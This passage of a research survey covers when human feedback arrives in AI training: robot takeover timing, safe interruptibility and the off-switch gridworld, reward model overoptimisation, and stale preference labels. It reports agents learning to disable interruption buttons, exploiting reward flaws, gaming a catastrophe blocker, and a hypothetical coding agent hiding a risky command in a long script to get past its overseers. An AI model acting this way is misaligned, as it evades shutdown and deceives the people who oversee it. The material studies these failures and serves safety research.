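When the expert takes over early, a fixed number of expert actions yields fewer recordings of the part the robot gets wrong. Suppose an attempt takes 200 steps, the robot fails only at the grasp, between steps 90 and 130, and the expert can supply 6,000 actions in total. If the expert takes over at the start, each recording uses 200 actions, which allows 30 recordings of the grasp. If the expert takes over at step 80, each recording uses 120 actions, which allows 50. At step 125, the recordings are shorter still, but the gripper may already have knocked the object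 over. The recordings would then show how to pick up a fallen object, not how to approach a standing one.

Zhao and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They compared their method with recordings of whole demonstrations and with a rule that handed control to the expert only after a failure. The rule did worse than whole demonstrations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. On the drawer task with the changed object position, the success rate was 42% with whole demonstrations and 35% with the rule.

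Their own method reached 66% on that task. It monitors the numbers that pass from the part of the policy that interprets images and instructions to the part that generates movements. From successful demonstrations, it learns the main patterns in these numbers. The robot requests help when the current numbers deviate from the patterns by more than a threshold $\gamma$, which changes after each takeover:

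$$\gamma_{i+1}=\gamma_i\,e^{-\beta y_i}$$

The value of $y_i$ depends on the expert's first few actions. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late, so $y_i=+1$ and the threshold falls. If the robot would have done almost the same as the expert, help probably came too early, so $y_i=-1$ and the threshold rises. Otherwise $y_i=0$ and the threshold stays the same. With $\beta=0.1$, each adjustment is about 10%. The robot can correct its timing after the event, as Zhu and colleagues' supervisors did with their ratings, but nobody has to rate anything. The adjustment improved success compared with a fixed threshold on the two tasks where the researchers tested it.

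In all the simulations, a program replaced the human expert, and the researchers assumed that it could finish the task from wherever it took over. They represented HG-DAgger with the rule that takes over only after a failure, although an attentive person may see a failure coming. The study therefore shows that late takeovers are a disadvantage, but not that people take over that late. The researchers also tested their method on a real robot that had to pick up a cable, pass it between its grippers and plug it into a board in an unfamiliar position. Their method did best, followed by human-gated takeover and then by whole demonstrations. But they tested only one task on the robot, and the results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials.

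An early takeover does less harm if the expert can hand control back after the difficult part, which Zhao and colleagues' expert never did. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), Tang and Zhi point out that people who switch by hand may keep control longer than necessary. The recording then contains more of what the robot could already do, which dilutes the correction. Their system returns control to the robot once the situation and the robot's intended action look like those in the demonstrations again. Across seven tasks, it led to higher average success than manual switching. It also beat recording more full demonstrations, with about 74% less recorded time.

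### Taking over before or after the error on real robots

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of human takeovers on a real robot arm. In one condition, the operator watched the arm and took over when something went wrong or seemed about to. In the other, the operator wore a headset that displayed the arm's planned path in the room, 1.5 seconds ahead, and could take over before the arm made a mistake. The researchers collected five corrected attempts per task in each condition.

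They trained policies on these corrections in two ways. The first trained the policy to copy the operator's actions, as in HG-DAgger. In the second, the policy kept generating the movements it would have made while the operator was in control, and training taught it to prefer the operator's movements to its own. The table shows success rates over 25 trials per task.

| Training method | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
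|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Mostly after errors | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Copying | Before errors | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Copying | Both | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preferences | Mostly after errors | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Preferences | Before errors | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Preferences | Both | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

When the robot learned by copying, the timing of corrections alone made little difference, but a mixture of two early and three late attempts did better on every task than either kind alone. This may be because early corrections show the robot how to avoid an error and late ones show it how to recover, and it needs to do both. When the robot learned from preferences, early corrections were clearly better, but the mixture did very badly, and the experiment doesn't show why. A developer therefore can't choose the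 best time to take over without knowing how the policy will learn from the corrections. Each kind of correction came from only five attempts per task, so an unusually good or bad set could have affected the results.

Late corrections also taught the robot to make recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, a side effect that success rates don't measure. In successful attempts, policies trained on early corrections made these unneeded movements about a tenth as often as those trained on late ones. The policies learn by copying what people do, and after late takeovers a large part of what people do is undo mistakes.

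### When people take over in practice

Most simulated supervisors react to a single bad action, but real people seem to wait longer. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and used a well-trained policy to estimate how good each situation and action was. People took over when the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground over the preceding steps, even though its current action was about as good as at other times.

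The researchers built a simulated supervisor that follows this pattern. If $V^*(s_t)$ is the estimated value of the situation at step $t$, the supervisor usually takes over when

$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<\delta$$

that is, when the value has risen by less than $\delta$ over the last $k$ steps. They ranked six learning methods with this supervisor and got exactly the same order as with real people. Supervisors that reacted to single bad actions, or took over at random, agreed less well with the human results. Six methods make for a small test, and the researchers had fitted $k$ and $\delta$ to human data. It is still a reason for caution about studies in which a program decides when to take over, including the humanoid experiment.

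The corrections were also worse than full demonstrations by the same kind of people. Some followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the right when the robot was learning to grasp it from the left. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use takeovers mainly as hints about what to try. Their robot gets a small bonus for the person's actions, on top of the reward for finishing the task. They keep the bonus from spreading to the steps before the takeover, where it would reinforce the behaviour that made the person step in. On three real-robot tasks, this raised success by 10–50% over other methods, with a single person providing the corrections.

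The first moments of a takeover are often the least useful part of the recording. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), operators corrected a policy shared by a fleet of robots. The developers discarded the start of each takeover because people hesitated or moved the controls abruptly. This makes a late takeover even worse, since the robot may need to learn from the moments when the person is still getting oriented.

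Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, tried to make the change of control smoother by averaging the person's commands with the robot's own. With corrections from experienced demonstrators, policies trained this way reached 70% and 50% success on two real-robot tasks, compared with 40% and 15% for HG-DAgger. The researchers attribute the improvement to the blended movements being smoother and closer to what the robot had already learned. They also measured when takeovers started and ended, but the data didn't settle whether the two methods differed in timing. Good timing helps little if the person can't do the task well through the controls. In a separate study, 14 people with little robotics experience supplied the corrections, and on one task, training with HG-DAgger on those corrections reduced the robot's success to zero.

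People also differ a great deal in how often they take over. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience each supervised a robot learning to hang up mugs. They were in control for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time in the first of three rounds, and for 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7% over all three rounds. The decline suggests that the robot improved, but it could also mean that the operators became more tolerant, as Zhu and colleagues expect of people who come to trust a robot.

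### When the robot requests help

A robot that decides for itself when to ask for help needs to predict when a person would want to take over. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows why the robot's uncertainty is a poor substitute for that prediction. In one of the paper's driving simulations, the car in front turned suddenly and the expert would have stepped in, but the robot's uncertainty stayed below the threshold for requesting help. Later in training, the robot requested help on a bend it could already handle.

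Their method instead trains a function to give low scores to the expert's actions and high scores to the robot's actions where they differ from the expert's. The robot asks for help when the score is unusually high. Training also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the robot can ask for help before the mistake. With this addition, 82% of test drives succeeded, compared with 57% without it, which again favours takeovers slightly before the error.

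HG-DAgger reached 61% in the same comparison, but the result depends on how one counts the expert's effort. Each method got 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. HG-DAgger's expert spent more than half of them watching and supplied about 900 actions, while the new method's expert supplied about 1,900. The comparison is fair if watching is as tiring as driving, but it is weak evidence of which method learns more from each correction. The expert was again a trained policy.

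Frequent help can also hide what the robot can do alone. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaced most human takeovers with two automatic assistants, one that steers the robot back towards a recorded demonstration and one that runs a scripted routine. A scheduler learns when to call them. At regular intervals, it also withholds their help to see how far the robot gets, and it does so for longer when the robot does well. On five real-robot tasks, the trained robots succeeded in 89.7% of trials, and the human intervention rate was 0.77%. A method in which a person made the corrections throughout training had a success rate of 83.7% and an intervention rate of 54%.

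With a large fleet, developers may stop using takeovers once the policy is good enough. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators corrected the robots only early on. Later, they reset the scene after each attempt and marked the attempt as a success or failure. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searched other robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the shared policy more often on what those robots had done. On a phone-packaging task, 96 robots learning this way raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The search left out the last third of a second of each failed attempt, partly because an operator may mark a failure slightly late.

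## What an agent learns from being interrupted

A person who stops an agent or overrides one of its actions changes what it learns, even if they never rate its work. If someone stops the billing agent from the earlier example at step 4, the training data contain nothing about steps 5 to 10, and the attempt gets whatever reward is given for a half-finished repair. A reviewer who reads the log of a finished attempt a month later can change the labels or the reward, but not the sequence of situations and actions.

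Interruptions often reduce an agent's reward, and training makes behaviour that earns less reward less likely. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only meant to keep it dry. In the same way, an agent could learn to disable its off switch.

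Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data is likely to introduce a bias too. For example, if people mostly stop a robot when it is about to hit something, the remaining attempts make its route look safer than it is.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. While it lasts, a second policy, $\pi^{INT}$, chooses the actions, for example by making the robot stand still or step back from a cliff. The training data then look as if the agent had chosen those actions itself. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

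$$INT_\theta(\pi)(a|s)=\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a|s)+(1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a|s)$$

Here $I(s)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a stop button. The probability that the agent obeys such a call at time $t$ is $\theta_t$.

A policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{INT}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ rises to 1 while the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for the original task:

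$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left(V^{\pi^*}_t-V^{\pi}_t\right)=0$$

$V^{\pi^*}_t$ is the return that the best policy would earn from time $t$ if nobody interrupted the agent again, and $V^{\pi}_t$ is what the agent's own policy would earn. Both start from the situation the agent has reached with interruptions. The agent ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

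The probability $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 because the agent must keep trying every action. If someone always stopped a robot at the same door, it would never find out what was behind it. So the stop button doesn't always work during training. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule $\theta_t=1-c'/\log t$ is sufficient, where $c'$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c'=1$, the agent still ignores about 7% of attempts to stop it after a million steps. A smaller $c'$ makes it more obedient but slows its exploration. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so $\theta_t$ could rise faster in practice.

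### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table, $Q(s,a)$, of the return they expect from each action in each state, and usually choose the action with the highest value. After an action $a_t$ earns a reward $r_t$ and leads to a new state $s_{t+1}$, Q-learning updates its table as follows:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\right]$$

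Sarsa uses almost the same rule:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left[r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new one in square brackets. Q-learning calculates the new estimate as if the agent will take the best known action next. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, even if a person forced it.

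In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or follow a route that earns 1 per step but passes through a state where people may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.5$, staying is worth $0.9+0.45+0.225+\dots=1.8$, and the route is worth 2 without interruptions. If people interrupt the agent in that state at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75. A Sarsa agent learns this lower value and stays where nobody interrupts it, while a Q-learning agent still values the route at 2 and takes it.

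The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, bounded rewards, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable rate. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its random exploration gradually fades. Orseau and Armstrong also found a simple fix for Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa. Its update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy rather than the one the person made it take.

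The guarantee can fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, since this keeps Adam from slowing both cars down. This could happen even if each car used an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that removing certain experiences from the data solves the problem for agents that learn only about their own actions, if they can detect interruptions.

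### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a small game. An agent has to cross a warehouse, drawn as a grid, to a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point per step, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps. The direct path goes through a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which means it must stay put for the rest of the attempt while still losing a point per step. The agent can disable the interruptions by making a detour to a button.

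In the code for DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the direct path takes 8 moves and the path through the button takes 12. The direct path therefore earns $50-8=42$ points if nothing stops the agent and $-100$ if something does:

$$0.5\times 42+0.5\times(-100)=-29$$

The detour through the button always earns $50-12=38$, which is 67 points more than the direct path earns on average. The detour would still earn more on average even if the chance of an interruption were only 3%. But the designers want the agent to take the direct path, so they use a separate score, hidden from the agent, that counts only attempts without a scheduled interruption. On this score, the direct path gets 42 and the detour gets 38.

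Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, didn't. A2C is on-policy, meaning it learns from the behaviour of its current policy, whereas Q-learning is off-policy and can learn the best policy while following another.

Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the researchers changed its code to record the move the agent actually made instead of the one it intended. During an interruption, the game replaced the agent's move left with a move up into a wall. If the data had paired the intended move left with the failure to get anywhere, the agent would have learned that moving left from that square often fails, as if the interruption were part of the warehouse.

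### Which agents adapt to interference

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between the agents to whether they learn on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't predict which agents adapt. They model interference as a modified-action decision process, which adds a function $P_A(a|\pi,s)$ to the usual states, actions and rewards. The function gives the probability that action $a$ actually occurs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This covers stop buttons, forbidden actions, damaged motors, and supervisors who inspect the whole policy before they let the agent act.

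The important property of an algorithm is the objective it satisfies once it has finished learning. The table also shows how Langlois and Everitt's agents behaved in the off-switch game and in a second game. In the second game, an agent on its way to a goal can drink whisky for a small reward, but then moves mostly at random.

| Algorithm | What it learns | Response to interference | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
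|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | The policy with the highest total reward | Adapts to all of it | Yes | No |
| Q-learning | The value of acting optimally from the next step on | Ignores it | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The value of following its own policy | Ignores it | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | The value of the actions that actually happen | Adapts to future interference but not to interference with the current action | Yes | No |

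Virtual Sarsa uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa. It is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. Standard Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they adapt in different ways.

The whisky game shows that ignoring interference has a drawback, because an agent that overlooks a stop button can overlook damage to itself in the same way. Developers can avoid this by recording the two differently. For interruptions, they would record the action that actually happened. For damage, they would record the action the agent intended, so that Q-learning treats the damage as part of its environment.

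In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In both, it could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward for an extra point. Completing it properly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. If the agent entered reality, a supervisor first tested its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the agent lost 3 points.

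Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. Standard Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which worked properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here, even though they earned the least reward, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

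### Blocking catastrophic actions

Sometimes developers want the agent to learn from an interruption. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame while an agent learned an Atari game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person replaced the action with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Unlike the robot takeovers that developers use as demonstrations, these interventions required no skill at the game, because the researchers chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

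Two of the researchers did the blocking, for about four and a half hours per game. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation on average, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples therefore took

$$0.8\times166\times120\approx 15{,}900\text{ seconds}$$

or about 4.4 hours. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions. This blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

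In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the first version of the blocker worked well until about 16 million frames into training. Then the agent discovered that it could move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The blocker presumably failed because the agent's position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose to almost 0.005 deaths per frame, the rate for an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Safe interruptibility would not have prevented this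 failure, because nothing interrupted the agent when it went to the corner, and it learned from the extra points as it would from any other reward.

Saunders and colleagues also tested penalties without blocking. After the period of human oversight, these agents still received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped them from causing one. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped entirely. Even with the blocker intercepting its actions, the Pong agent kept attempting about one catastrophe per 100 games. Its attempts became rarer only when the researchers switched off learning, which suggests that it kept forgetting what the penalties had taught it. An agent that is only penalized after the event also has to cause a catastrophe before it can learn from it.

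Human blocking takes much more of a person's time when catastrophes are rare. If the Pong agent had already learned to avoid most of them, so that only one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, and the researchers estimate that human blocking would take at least a year.

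### How far the theory applies to language models

The guarantees for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa don't carry over to language models. The proofs assume that the agent visits every state again and again, but a language model rarely sees exactly the same text twice. Developers also usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly make the actions from well-rewarded attempts more likely. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues write that policy-gradient methods such as A2C, which learned to press the button, are not safely interruptible as they stand. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, in a small game that favoured the actions the agent's policy made least likely. REINFORCE behaved unlike the other four algorithms, and they left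 the explanation to future work.

Developers still have to decide what to do with an interrupted attempt. Suppose people stop a coding agent whenever it announces a risky command, and the developers give each stopped attempt a reward of 0. If other attempts earn more, policy-gradient training makes everything the agent did in the stopped attempts less likely, including announcing the command. An agent that hides the command in a long script may get it past the same people and earn the full reward. If the developers instead discard the stopped attempts, the model learns only from the rest, including some with problems that nobody noticed.

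A language-model agent also often sees the interruption, because a message telling it to stop becomes part of the text it works from, but Orseau and Armstrong's method depends on keeping interruptions from looking like part of the task. A model that can read its instructions may also work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, even if nobody interrupted it during training. Changing how it learns from interruptions would not remove that reason to avoid being shut down.

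## Feedback on an older version of the model

When people compare a chatbot's answers, they judge the version of the model that wrote them. Training then changes the model, and it starts to write answers that nobody has judged. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) illustrates how much the model can change with a measurement from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). During training, the model's answers became on average more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as likely as they had been under the original model.

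An old label can remain correct but become less useful. If someone carefully preferred answer A to answer B in March, A is probably still the better answer in June. But by June the model may no longer write anything like A or B, so training on that label would do little to improve its current answers.

Developers usually bridge the gap with a reward model, which can score any new answer immediately. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) calls this kind of training "on-policy, but pseudo-labeled". The model learns from its own current answers, but their scores are predictions based on judgments of older ones. The samples are fresh and the labels are not. Researchers use the word "online" for fresh samples, fresh labels or both, so it helps to separate them:

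| Arrangement | Answers the model trains on | Human or simulated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Offline preference training | Collected before training | Collected before training |
| RLHF with a fixed reward model | Written by the current model | Collected before training |
| Asynchronous RLHF | Written by a slightly earlier version | Usually collected before training |
| Iterated RLHF | Written by the current model | Renewed in every round |

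### An early warning from Pong

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips throughout training, so their feedback kept covering what the agent had recently learned to do. The system requested labels less often as training went on, halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. The researchers wanted a good reward model early on, but also some labels for situations the agent would reach only later. The schedule seems to have mattered, and progress on one simulated robot was irregular because a contractor didn't follow it.

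The researchers also tried gathering all the labels at the start, using a program with access to the true score in place of the human judges. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably contained little about scoring.

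These were small networks that learned games and movements from scratch. The result was an early demonstration of the problem, but developers can't use it to decide how often to collect new labels for a modern language model.

### How far a model can move from its labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the problem grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained other "proxy" reward models, most of them much smaller, on 90,000 of those labels. When they then trained a language model to score well on one proxy, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score peaked and then fell.

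This is called overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the labelled data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better. The language model then writes answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where the rule fails.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the trained model $\pi$ had moved from the initial one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

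$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer $y$ the same probability, and grows as the trained model favours answers that the initial one would rarely have written. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much the gold score gains from moving away from the initial model, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain erodes. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the derivative is zero.

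Suppose $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$. The gold score is 1.7 at a distance of 3, peaks at 2.2 at a distance of about 7.4, and falls to 1.3 at a distance of 15. At a distance of about 20, the model is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. The score from the reward model that guides the training rises throughout.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more labels also led to better gold scores. Adding a penalty for moving away from the initial model had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues suspect that this depends on the training settings.

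Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), don't use a separate reward model. DPO trains the model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. These methods still have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score.

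### Fresh answers, old labels

Fresh answers can help even when their scores come from old labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this on four public datasets of comparisons in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled the data and later judged the results. The offline method learned directly from these labels, while the online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which then judged the policy's current answers. At the same distance from the initial model, the online policies were generally better, and their peak performance was higher on all four datasets.

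Tang and colleagues then saved all the labelled answers that an online policy had trained on, shuffled their order, and trained another copy of the initial model on them. On most datasets, this copy did little better than ordinary offline training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but beyond a certain point performance dropped sharply. The initial model also learned little from comparisons between answers by a fully trained, much better model. An answer seems to be most useful while the model is still likely to write something similar. But this depends on the training method, because shuffling made little difference when the model simply learned to imitate the better answer in each pair.

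The experiment also showed that the labels became outdated. The preference model agreed with the 11-billion-parameter judge less often as the policy moved further from the answers in the original data.

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how old the answers used for training can be. In ordinary RLHF, some chips sit idle while the model writes and others while it trains. Writing the next answers during training on the last ones saves time, but those answers then come from an earlier version of the model. In the experiment, the model wrote enough summaries for $N$ updates at once, with $N$ between 1 and 64. A run had 256 updates, so at $N=64$ the model wrote new summaries only four times. A fixed reward model, trained on labels from a larger model, scored the summaries.

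With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, results were similar for $N=1$ and $N=2$ but got worse for larger $N$. Old answers did less harm with an online version of DPO and with larger policies, but a larger reward model didn't reduce the harm. The researchers then trained a chatbot with 8 billion parameters on answers that were one update old, using a reward model trained on GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time, the same rate as with fresh answers, and training took 38% less time.

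Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with a different 8-billion-parameter model in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used DPO and changed only how often the latest version of the model replaced the copy that wrote the answers. A fixed reward model scored the chat answers, and a program checked the mathematics. GPT-4 judged the final chat answers.

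| Writing model replaced | Chat: win rate on AlpacaEval | Mathematics: accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 updates | Not reported | 58.9% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7% | Not reported |
| Every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |

The first row shows the model before training. Most of the benefit came from replacing the writing model at all, and in mathematics replacing it every 100 updates was enough. But on a second chat test, with GPT-4o as the judge, replacing it every 10 updates gave a score of 43.0 and replacing it every update gave 50.4, so more frequent replacement can still help.

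Newer methods can train on older answers by correcting for their age. The usual correction weights each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Suppose one answer in a batch of 100 has become 50 times as likely and the other 99 half as likely. The first then counts 100 times as much as each of the others, and the batch carries only about as much information as four equally weighted answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a sharp drop of this kind predicts unstable training. Their method takes smaller steps when the drop occurs, and training remained stable on mathematics and general reasoning with answers up to 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that training on older answers matched or beat GRPO, a standard method that uses fresh ones, on competition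 mathematics and programming.

Programs can often check answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a checker doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. These results therefore show that a model can learn from fairly old answers, but not that it can learn from a reward model based on old human judgments.

### New labels during training

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training in rounds. If developers collect new labels and train a new reward model $k$ times, at equal distances along the way, the gold score becomes

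$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the score at a distance of 15 from 1.3 to 7.6. The formula holds only if every round works as well as the first. New rounds leave $\alpha$ unchanged, so they don't reduce the error from noise in the reward model's scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds on small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), again using a larger reward model to supply the labels. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 (a distance of 14), whereas after four rounds it stayed positive. However, the gains became small after the third round and some overoptimisation remained, so the formula is too optimistic.

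The best reward models learned from the labels of all rounds. They did better partly because they had more data. When Wolf and colleagues kept the total number of labels constant, a mixture of old and new labels was only slightly better than the newest labels alone.

New labels could also come too late. A policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover when the researchers continued training it with a better reward model. Restarting from the initial model each round was more reliable, even though it threw away the training done so far.

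*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) has the shortest delays. Its system updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched an offline version that had used 200,000, all between answers from the initial model. Part of the improvement came from how the system selected comparisons. For each question, it wrote sixteen answers and sent the pair with the least certain predicted outcome to be judged. Without this selection, it still did much better than the offline version.

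The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same model also measured the final performance. Unlike people, it could answer immediately. The researchers expect a thousandfold saving with a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation.

A system can also collect new labels only where the old ones are no longer enough. *AERO* (2026) sends a pair of answers to an outside judge when its reward models disagree about which is better, and otherwise uses the reward models' shared preference as the label. It trains the policy on both kinds of label but trains the reward models only on the outside judge's, because training them on their own labels would gradually corrupt them.

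### How fresh the feedback has to be

How much the model has changed since a label was collected matters more than the label's age. If developers pause training while people label answers, labels that take a month to collect are as current as labels that take an hour, but if training continues, even an hour may be too long. Developers can check whether their labels are out of date by having people judge a small sample of the model's current answers and comparing those judgments with the reward model's predictions. When the two agree less often than before, it is time to collect more labels.

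Answers can safely be a few updates old, and much older with the right corrections. Each new batch of labels needs to arrive before the model passes its peak. No fixed number of updates between batches guarantees this, because the peak depends on the reward model and the number of labels.

Slow, careful labels can therefore be less effective than quick ones. In the example with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.3$, four rounds of quick labels have the same effect as raising $\alpha$ by $0.3\times\log 4$, or about 0.42. Careful labels collected once would have to raise $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 1.32 to do as well. They might do so if the quick labels were very noisy. But even perfect judgments of the initial model's answers may not cover a trick that the model discovers later.

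None of these experiments directly compared slow and quick human judges, and models or programs supplied the labels in all the controlled comparisons. People make mistakes that a gold model doesn't. If they consistently prefer answers that only look right, as can happen when a model has been trained to convince them, fresh labels will repeat the error.

 

Developers can keep labels both careful and fresh by collecting them in batches. They can collect 2,500 comparisons at a time, each batch on the model's latest answers, rather than all 10,000 before training. They then have to wait between rounds, but the wait is shorter when ordinary use produces the labels, as when developers train a coding assistant on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

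## Judging before or after the consequences are known

Even a fresh and careful label can be wrong if the person who gives it doesn't know what the work will lead to. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is predicting how well its advice will turn out. Such a rating is foresight feedback, whereas hindsight feedback comes from someone who has already seen the real or simulated consequences.

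Two papers draw opposite conclusions about whether to judge before or after the consequences are known. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have evaluators judge a chatbot's advice only after they see simulated consequences. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that approval of an agent's actions should not depend on observed consequences.

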